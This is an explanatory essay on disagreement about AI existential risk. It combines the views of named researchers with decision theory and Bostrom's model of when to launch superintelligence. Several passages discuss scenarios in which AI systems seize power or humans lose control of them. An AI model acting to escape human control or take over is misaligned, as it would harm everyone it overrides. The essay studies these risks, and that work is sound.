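# Rationality, values and disagreement about AI risk

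## What do people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will severely harm people. Its gravest form is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Researchers, executives, politicians and voters disagree about how seriously to take the risk of such a catastrophe, and whether companies should keep building more capable systems, slow down or stop. Much of the argument is about superintelligence (AI more competent than any human expert) and alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values.

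In autumn 2026 several of the best-known people in the AI risk debate agreed that AI was advancing fast but drew opposite conclusions. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. In a public thread he accused both firms of gambling with people's lives. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from existing models was low. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning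 a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, but he believed the company was trying its best.

Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, has liked generative AI since he first tried ChatGPT in 2022. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he argued that any AI powerful enough to threaten the species would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. He worries more about people using AI to hurt other people, and he still favours international cooperation on AI security. Matthew Barnett had gone further in January. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argued for speeding AI up because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today.

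These people don't divide neatly into two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, for example, wrote in Interconnects' *one resignation turned the embers* that complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are well worth debating. He complained that the September uproar had left very little room for anyone who holds both opinions.

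### Probability, stakes and action

"How worried are you about AI?" combines three questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be compared with the benefits people would give up to avoid it, and what anyone should do.

One source of disagreement is how likely particular outcomes are. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about whether an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They differ on how far a feedback loop would go, in which AI systems make AI research more efficient, the research produces better AI systems, and these find further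 efficiencies, even if the supply of chips stays fixed and the supply of data roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence that the loop would run long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. This part of their disagreement doesn't depend on either man's values.

An intelligence explosion would not by itself be a catastrophe, and the two also differed over how AI systems would treat people if they vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and over how reassuring it is that current systems are mostly pleasant. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe combines several such judgements and is usually conditional. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that humans will probably lose control unless the AI companies slow down substantially. Someone can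 think disaster is likely on the present course and still expect to live, because they expect the course to change.

People can also disagree about the stakes, and Barnett is unusually explicit about his view of them. He would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that faster medical progress might have saved nearly a billion of the people who would die in that decade. His reasoning can be reconstructed from a world population of about eight billion. Ten points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths, compared with under 100 million from a year's delay. One point amounts to 80 million, compared with nearly a billion from a ten-year delay. The comparison depends partly on a forecast, since nobody knows whether AI will deliver the cures,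 and partly on a decision about whom to count. Barnett counts only people now living. Someone who accepted all his probabilities but also gave weight to the people who would never be born after an extinction would see a much stronger case for caution.

People can agree on the likelihood and stakes of AI risk and still disagree about what to do, as Hubinger and Coxon show. Coxon asked why AI developers are still building AI if they truly believe it could kill everyone. His answer for Anthropic was that the staff understand the stakes, believe no one else will act responsibly, and conclude that they must get there first. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes the same dilemma across the industry, where companies may fall behind if they slow down or lose control if they press ahead. An employee who expects rivals to keep racing regardless can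 stay for the same reason Coxon left. That employee and Coxon disagree about what other companies and governments would do.

In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes this split among people who are all badly frightened. He sets out a Plan A, which is to work for a global pause that would hopefully last decades, and a Plan C in case no such pause comes. In Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously build up a lead over those that do not, use it to do alignment research with the most advanced systems available, and release their own superintelligence just before the others catch up. Alexander calls this dangerous. He wants people to work as hard as they can for the pause and keep Plan C as a backup, and he objects to the doctrine that every careful company must stop at once whatever its rivals do. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and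 has joined OpenAI's board, holds a different position. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, on the current path, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano wants the companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

### Values and rationality

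A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants because it leads to something else. Someone who plays the piano for pleasure values playing terminally and having the piano tuned instrumentally. Support for faster or slower AI development is nearly always instrumental. Barnett wants acceleration for the sake of health and prosperity, and Coxon wants a slowdown for the sake of survival. Hardly anyone is against health or survival, so people who disagree about the policy may have much the same terminal values, though they may weigh them very differently.

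Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants, as when a woman sees black clouds and raises her estimate of the chance of rain. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's values, given one's beliefs. If she expects rain and hates wet clothes, she takes an umbrella. A person can have either kind of rationality without the other. Someone who forecasts the weather perfectly may still leave the umbrella at home out of laziness, while someone who believes without evidence that it always rains is instrumentally rational to carry one every day.

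Expected utility combines beliefs and values in one number, the sum of each possible outcome's value to the chooser multiplied by its probability. Say the chance of rain is 30%, a soaking would cause the woman 10 units of annoyance, and carrying an umbrella would cause her 2. Her expected annoyance without the umbrella is 3, so she takes it. Her friend minds carrying an umbrella as much as she does but minds a soaking half as much. His expected annoyance without one is 1.5, so he leaves his behind. They agree about the chance of rain, and neither has made a mistake. Barnett's comparison of delays has the same form, with lives as the units.

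### Where a disagreement about action can come from

When two people look at AI and choose differently, there are five main candidates for the cause.

They may have different information. People inside the AI companies see models that the public has not seen, which is one reason Curi and colleagues thought it reckless to ignore their alarm. Coxon adds that senior people express fears in private which they tone down for the press. (Critics suspect the reverse, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour them. If so, public statements are a poor guide to what anyone there believes. Coxon denies that the fear is a marketing stunt.)

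People may disagree about AI risk because they have different priors, meaning the probabilities they give a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. Barnett starts from aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia, which grew safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Charlie Guthmann, commenting under the essay, starts from chimpanzees, arguing that an observer five million years ago might not have foreseen much about humans but could have guessed that their arrival would go badly for chimps. If both saw the same record of well-behaved chatbots, they would probably still reach different estimates of the risk.

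People who disagree about AI risk may have different terminal values, such as how much weight they give to people not yet born. Terminal values can be hard to identify. Barnett's presumption of liberty over caution sounds like one, but he defends it by pointing to the poverty and disease that free innovation has reduced. He may value liberty as a means, in which case evidence about its results could change his mind.

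People who disagree about AI risk may mean different things by the same words. Lambert complains that people use "existential risk" to refer to different events, and he credits Hubinger with at least being clear. The complaint is fair, because the usual definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. It includes a future in which humans survive permanently under the rule of machines, with no say in anything. Two people may therefore expect the same future but put the risk at 20% and 2%, because only one of them counts outcomes like this.

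People may also disagree about AI risk because one of them is reasoning badly. Lambert thinks staff at the leading AI companies work with a "religious energy" that distorts their sense of technical progress. He also grants that many of them have forecast AI's abilities better than he did, which weakens his charge a good deal. Part of Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil makes the opposite charge, under a heading about people being in denial over how good AI already is. Both charges hint at motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants to be true. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a motive to find the risk small, while a campaigner who has spent ten years warning about it has a motive to find it large. Such motives are a reason to check someone's reasoning, but they don't show that it is wrong.

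*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, classifies disagreements by subject, as factual, causal, forecasting, definitional or evaluative. The five causes above describe how a disagreement arose. The two schemes do not correspond one to one, since a disagreement over a forecast could come from private information, different priors or a mistake.

The causes of disagreement also combine. Barnett gives great weight to people now alive, thinks the probability of extinction from AI is very low, and doubts that delay would lower it by much. If he is right about delay, his values hardly matter to the conclusion, because a pause that adds almost no safety is a bad choice even for most people who care intensely about future generations. In such cases it helps to look for the crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. Barnett has more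 or less named one of his, since he would accept a year's delay if he were shown that it removes ten percentage points of extinction risk.

Faulty reasoning is the only one of the five causes that counts against a person's rationality. Someone who lacks information is irrational only if they refuse to look for it when the matter is important and looking would take little effort. Unusual values may be open to moral objection, but that is different from an accusation of bad reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether a prior can be unreasonable in itself.

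### Two claims

People who dislike the charge of irrationality tend to make two claims. The first is that two fully rational people could share every belief about AI, make no error, and still choose opposite policies because their terminal values differ. The second is that explaining an opponent's position by irrationality is condescending and unsupported.

The claim about values concerns what is possible, so it could be true even if most actual disagreements were about forecasts, as the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil largely is. The claim about condescension concerns real people, and it combines a complaint about manners with a complaint about evidence. Those complaints need separate answers, because a diagnosis of bad reasoning can be correct even if it is rude. An explanation based on values can also be polite but wrong. For example, it would be a mistake to tell Barnett that he simply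 cares less about the future, since he denies disregarding future generations and rests much of his case on how little anyone can predict about them.

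## How can two rational people share every belief and still choose differently?

The argument that rational people could agree about the risks of AI and still want opposite policies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
2. The utilities in this calculation express that person's own values.
3. A rational person's values must be consistent with one another, but rationality does not select them.
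4. So two rational people can agree on every probability, assign different utilities to the outcomes, and choose opposite options.

The woman who takes her umbrella and the friend who leaves his at home illustrate the conclusion. The first premise is widely accepted, since expected utility theory is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). But the entry also lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people cannot compare, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk.

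The consistency required by the third premise rules out some preferences. Say a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Starting with a ticket to Amsterdam, he swaps it for Bangkok, swaps Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pays a few dollars to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. He now has his original ticket and less money, and his preferences would lead him to repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many conclude that rational preferences can't be circular, though the argument doesn't establish which city the traveller should like best.

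The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Some philosophers think reason can rule out certain values even when they are consistent, and decision theory doesn't settle whether they are right. Even if they are, two rational people could share every belief and still choose differently, as long as reason allowed more than one set of values.

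### What the theorems prove

Much of the support for the first premise comes from two mathematical results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the earlier one in 1944. It concerns lotteries with known probabilities and relies on a way of measuring how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose a traveller with consistent preferences ranks Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until she has no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

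Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed four things about such a person. She can compare any two lotteries (Completeness), and her preferences don't run in a circle (Transitivity). When she ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one (Continuity). When she chooses between two lotteries, she ignores any part they share (Independence). They proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

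There are no established odds of an AI catastrophe, so the theorem Leonard Savage published in 1954 fits the problem better. Savage considered options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, without assuming any probabilities in advance. He proved that if a person's preferences among such options satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function and one utility function (again apart from the choice of zero and unit) together represent her as maximising expected utility. The underlying idea is that if someone can win the same prize by betting on heads or on tails, and she picks heads, she presumably thinks heads more likely.

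Neither theorem requires any particular values. Someone who wants humanity to flourish for a billion years can satisfy every axiom, and so can someone who cares only about next year. Savage's axioms also don't require beliefs to fit the evidence, so a person could satisfy all of them while being almost certain that the moon is hollow.

How much the theorems justify is also disputed. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems cannot establish that people should maximise expected utility. A theorem may show that we can describe a consistent person as a maximiser without showing that she ought to be one.

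The axioms have critics too, and the best-known objection to Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, a lottery has a hundred tickets. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many now choose the $2,500 gamble. The second pair of options is the first pair with the $2,400 removed from tickets 35 to 100. Those tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes, so by Independence they shouldn't affect the choice. Yet many people switch, and they don't seem irrational for doing so.

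The argument from values requires only that maximising expected utility is one rational way to choose, even if there are others, which is a weaker claim than its first premise. If Allais's gamblers are rational, then rational people can also differ in their attitudes to risk, so two people with the same beliefs and utilities could still choose differently if one minds risk more.

### The risk threshold

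The calculation can be reduced to one number for each person. Imagine a choice between building an advanced AI system and not building it, where building leads either to a good outcome or to an existential catastrophe. Let G be the gain if AI goes well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against not building. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if people build the system. The expected utility of building, compared with not building, is

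(1 − p) × G − p × L

A person builds when this is above zero. Rearranging, she builds when

p < G / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is her risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which she would rather not build. We can measure it the way we measured Bangkok, with not building as the middle option. If someone has no preference between not building and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of the good outcome, their threshold is one quarter.

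Only the ratio of G to L matters, which is convenient because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no common unit across people. Two travellers may make identical choices even if one is thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it is only the least bad option. Thresholds are probabilities, so we can compare them between people without knowing whose feelings are stronger.

Suppose Ruth thinks the gain if AI goes well is four times as large as the loss from a catastrophe. Her threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Tom thinks the loss is ninety-nine times as large as the gain, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The table shows each person's expected utility from building, in their own units, at three values of p on which they agree.

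| Shared p | Ruth (G = 4, L = 1) | Tom (G = 1, L = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +3.975: builds | +0.5: builds |
| 10% | +3.5: builds | −9: does not build |
| 95% | −0.75: does not build | −94: does not build |

Ruth and Tom choose differently when their shared estimate is 10%, and neither has made a mistake. They would agree at 0.5% or 95%, although their values would differ just as much. When two people share an estimate and face the same two options, different values can lead them to different choices only if the estimate lies between their thresholds. Ruth's and Tom's thresholds are very far apart. A third person with a threshold of 5% would make the same choice as Tom at 10%, and the two of them might never notice that their values differed.

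Real people have named thresholds as far apart as these. *quick polls on agi doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers what probability of doom would make it unacceptable to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area). The median answer was 1%, and one person answered 80%. At most seven people responded, so the median is weak evidence about anyone else. The person who answered 80% also expected that AI systems that took control would probably still help people with problems such as poverty and ageing. Much of what this person counted as doom was therefore fairly mild, which makes L small.

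One commenter rejected the question of what probability of doom is acceptable. Any answer, the commenter argued, amounts to naming the share of the world's population one is willing to kill in expectation, and no benefit makes a million or a billion deaths acceptable. A reply pointed out that even a 0.01% risk of extinction implies about a million expected deaths, while AI might save billions of people over the coming decades.

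Refusing to accept any risk at all conflicts with Continuity. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Anyone who satisfies Continuity and sees some gain in AI going well has a threshold above zero, though it could be one in a billion. The commenter also objected to anyone deciding unilaterally to take such a gamble. That objection is harder to answer with the formula, because G and L measure how good the outcomes are and leave out who is entitled to risk other people's lives.

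In the formula, p must also be the probability of catastrophe if people build the system, a condition that casual estimates often leave out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, complains about this in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* ("p(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe). He wants the number to depend on a stated action, and he warns that people with the same number may have very different models of what would happen. One person at 10% may fear terrorists with AI-designed viruses, while another fears AI systems seizing power. They could have identical values and still want different safeguards, so agreeing on p is far from sharing every belief.

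### What a choice reveals

Outsiders often see only what people do and have to guess at the reasons, which can differ even when the choice is the same. For example, an engineer who puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% and has a threshold of 50% will build, and so will a colleague who puts it at 5% and has a threshold of 10%. The engineer thinks catastrophe is six times as likely as the colleague does, but weighs the loss no more heavily than the gain. The colleague weighs the loss nine times as heavily as the gain.

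Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains why even a complete record of someone's choices can leave their beliefs undetermined. Suppose we replace the person's real probabilities with any other nonzero probabilities, then multiply the utilities in each state of the world by the old probability divided by the new one. Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so every expected utility and every choice does too.

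If we lower the engineer's p from 30% to 5%, we can keep the same choices by multiplying the utilities in the catastrophe state by 6 (30/5) and those in the good state by about 0.74 (70/95). The loss is then about eight times the gain, which gives a threshold of about 11%. Someone with this p and threshold could therefore make exactly the same choices as the engineer, including on any bets about how AI will turn out.

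This seems to contradict Savage, who derived a unique probability from choices. He could do so because he assumed that a prize is worth the same to a person in every state of the world. Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a disease and may recover within a year. Suppose she is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put the chance of continued paralysis at 10%. But she loves him, and may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a chance of 25%. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage admitted that the problem was serious, but said he would put up with it because he had no better theory.

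Bets on human extinction have the same problem in an extreme form, because money is worthless to a dead winner. Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a related matter in which the person has no separate stake. Suppose the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug. His wife cares whether he recovers but, for any given state of his health, not whether he took the drug. Her bets can therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he took the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Combined with the known 50%, those two probabilities determine how likely she thinks he is to recover. The method might work for an AI disaster that most people would survive, but not for extinction, since some of the bets would have to pay out after everyone was dead.

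The simplest alternative is to ask people for their p and their threshold in separate questions, as the forum poll did, though they may answer carelessly or strategically.

### Agreement for different reasons

People's reasons are just as hard to infer when they agree. Suppose Ruth now puts p at 90%, with her threshold still at 80%, while Tom puts p at 2%, with his still at 1%. Both oppose building. Ruth would accept a very large risk for the benefits, but she thinks this one is even larger. Tom thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but he wants near-certainty that it won't happen. If Ruth came to accept Tom's estimate of 2%, she would want to build, and their agreement would end. If Tom came to accept Ruth's 90%, he would oppose building even more strongly.

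The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), meaning that people share a preference but not the reasons for it. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Modernisers in the poor country support the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that a way of life they consider backward will disappear. Traditionalists support it because they expect only a little extra trade and convenience, which would leave the traditions they value intact. If the traditionalists believed the modernisers' forecast, they would presumably oppose the bridge.

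In Mongin's mathematical version, two people make the same choice despite disagreeing about both probabilities and outcomes. One thinks a certain event is more likely than not and prefers outcome A to B, while the other thinks the event is less likely than not and prefers B to A. Both will choose an option that yields A if the event happens and B if it doesn't over an option that does the reverse. Ruth and Tom disagree less than this, since both rank a good AI outcome above not building, and not building above catastrophe. Mongin shows that, on Savage's axioms, any two people who have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many choices.

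Mongin assumes that everyone involved is rational. He criticizes the Pareto principle, the rule that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. He argues that a policymaker should care about people's reasons as well as their preferences, and that when the reasons conflict, unanimity alone isn't enough to decide what to do. The policymaker therefore has to know people's reasons, which their choices may not reveal. Mongin sets this problem aside in a note by excluding cases where the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world.

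Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who quit his job to work on one of the dangers he worries about, describes a real alliance of this sort in *Conflicted on AI Politics* (2025). He fears that AI will let ordinary people create pandemics, make totalitarian surveillance easier, and gradually take over critical systems without adequate safeguards. But he is inclined to favour new technology, and he finds many of his allies' objections weak. They object to AI's use of energy and water, its unreliability, its effect on art and its automation of particular tasks. Given a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down, he and they would all slow it down.

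Kaufman is torn about what to do. He writes that political movements usually need allies with very different values, but he also thinks reflexive opposition to building things has harmed housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He has decided to keep objecting to arguments he thinks are wrong, while putting more thought into emphasising where he and his allies agree.

Some of this disagreement is about facts rather than values. Kaufman, for example, thinks people massively overstate AI's use of energy and water. The alliance is still fragile in the way Mongin's theory would suggest. Someone whose main worry is water might drop out once data centres stopped using much of it, and a law limiting data centres' water use would do nothing about pandemics.

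Some people who agree about AI are even more unlikely allies. In a New York Times column, *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?*, Goldberg (2025) wrote that a post by the right-wing pundit Matt Walsh summed up her view of AI precisely, although she disagrees with him about basically everything else.

### Different values or different forecasts?

One objection to the argument from values is that many apparent clashes of terminal values are really disagreements about means. For instance, people who argue over the minimum wage may all want poor workers to be better off but disagree about whether raising it would eliminate those workers' jobs.

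The objection applies to risk thresholds too, because G and L depend on forecasts as well as values. Imagine two people who care only about saving the lives of people now alive and count each life equally. Both think a catastrophe would kall all eight billion. One expects AI to save two billion people from early death if it goes well, which gives a threshold of 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. The other expects it to save 80 million, for a threshold of about 1%. At a shared p of 10%, they would choose differently because they disagree about medicine, even though they have the same terminal values. An observer could easily mistake this for one of them caring less about human life.

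Thresholds also depend on what would happen if nobody built the system, or if one company held back while others went ahead. Tom's threshold was 1% when he assumed that not building was safe. Suppose he comes to believe that not building would leave a 5% chance of an equally bad catastrophe, from a rival's AI or an engineered pandemic, and that a good AI outcome would remove this danger. His threshold rises to about 6%, though his values haven't changed. The forum poll listed several factual questions to consider before naming a threshold, including how much safer a pause would make AI and whether a temporary pause would become permanent.

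*Why They Disagree* compares what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI, and includes a good example of a dispute about means. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks. He expects each new danger to bring its own countermeasure, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence under control for ever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

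This supports the objection only up to a point. Two people who call extinction unacceptable agree that it is very bad, but they might still have thresholds of 5% and 0.01%. To find out whether they do, we would have to ask them both to assume that AI would save two billion lives if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, and that nothing terrible would happen without it. If they then named similar thresholds, their original disagreement came from their forecasts. If one still said 5% and the other 0.01%, the difference would have to come from their values or their attitudes to risk.

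## Which differences in values change what a rational person would do about AI?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a model that makes it easy to test how much values matter, since anyone can change its values and leave its forecasts alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence on a person-affecting view, where all that matters is how it affects those already alive. On an impersonal view, future lives count in full, even those whose existence depends on our choices.

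Bostrom became known for arguing from the impersonal view that reducing existential risk should come first, so the paper shocked some of his readers. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

### Counting only people now alive

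Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He estimates that without it, the average person alive today would live another 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would still die in accidents, but on average they would live another 1,400 years.

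Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, x would have to be below about 33%. The two limits differ only because they assume different forecasts about medicine.

The general condition for launching is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

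Here m0 is a person's annual risk of death before superintelligence, and m1 is the annual risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before and q1 after. In the first example, m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400 and q0 equals q1. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. In the version with 60 years, it would rise from 33.3% to 66.7%.

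Bostrom also works out how long people should wait. He assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the cut is 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Meanwhile, people go on dying at the old rate. The table shows the delay that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive.

| Annual safety progress | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
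|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted the error, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.)

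The longest delays come when the risk is very high and falls slowly, because a long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls quickly and achieves nothing if it doesn't fall at all.

Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to jump once researchers can test the actual system, and to slow after they solve the easiest problems. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months, and by 25% over the year after that. The best pause before launch lasts about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

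Many of the delays in the table are probably too short, even for someone who shares Bostrom's values. The model gives everyone a 1/40 chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right but puts too many of the deaths in the early years, which exaggerates the harm of a short wait. For a 20% risk and 10% annual progress, the delay in the table is eight months. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives about eleven years, or somewhat less if we allow for today's population growing older.

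Age also affects when a person should want superintelligence to be launched. Suppose two people each care only about their own lifespan, and the risk from launching falls by 10% a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so she loses almost nothing by waiting another year while the risk falls. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year should launch at once if the risk is below about 36%. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier date for the world.

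### The same forecast, opposite decisions

Suppose Nadia and Owen agree that superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of extinction if people built it now, and 2% if they waited 20 years. They also accept Bostrom's annual death rates of 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after it. Nadia counts only the life-years of people now alive, while Owen counts only whether humanity survives.

If people build now, Nadia expects 0.9 × 1,400, or 1,260 years of life per person. If they wait, the average person lives through 15.7 of the next 20 years, has a 61% chance of still being alive at the launch, and then has a 98% chance of surviving it. That comes to about 848 years, so Nadia would build now. Owen compares a 90% chance of survival with a 98% chance and would wait. (With the actual death rate, waiting would be worth nearly 1,200 years. Nadia would still build now, but by a much smaller margin.)

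Nadia isn't necessarily selfish, since she gives a stranger's life as much weight as her own. Commenters on the paper argued about this. One compared the person-affecting view to that of someone who would kill anybody to stay alive. Another replied that many people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold such views, because it isn't obvious that altruism requires creating new happy people.

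Owen's values don't always favour delay either. If superintelligence would end other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, he would build it now as long as those dangers carried more than a 0.43% chance of extinction each year.

Most people presumably care about both the living and the future of humanity. In this example, waiting loses about 412 years of life per living person and raises humanity's chance of survival by eight percentage points. Someone who cares about both should wait if they think humanity's future is worth more than 412/0.08, or about 5,150 years of life for each person now alive, which is less than four of Bostrom's 1,400-year lives.

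Bostrom himself has put the value of the future far higher. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he observed that every year of delay in settling space wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives. Because the resources will last so long, even a very long delay wastes only a small share of them, while extinction forfeits them all. If they last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them. A person who wants as many good lives as possible should accept that delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.

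In a later paper, from 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this claim in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay attacking the 2026 paper. It implies a future of at least ten million billion lives, or more than a million for each person alive today. Someone who gave each of those lives even one ten-thousandth of the weight of a present one would side with Owen.

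The old and new papers don't contradict each other, because they evaluate outcomes for different people. Bostrom originally meant to cover the impersonal view in the 2026 paper too, but left it for later work that he admitted "might never get done".

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could still want to delay AI by a decade if they give a little weight to future generations. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. With a 20% risk and 10% annual safety progress, the best delay for living people is eight months, which gives each of them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait eleven years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. The delay grew by at least four years in every case the commenter tried. The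 commenter called the method crude, and people might refuse even a 10% sacrifice.

### Caring less about the future

Pure time preference is caring less about something merely because it happens later. In one forum exchange, a participant attributed disagreement about AI risk to people's discount rates, the percentage by which they reduce the value of an outcome for each year of delay. Another replied that AI timelines are too short for discounting to explain much.

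Discounting the future makes little difference to how much a catastrophe counts if it is only a few years away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm five years away loses about 14% of its weight, but a benefit 200 years away loses more than 99%. Even if superintelligence arrives in five years, much of what people hope to gain from it, or fear losing, would come long after that.

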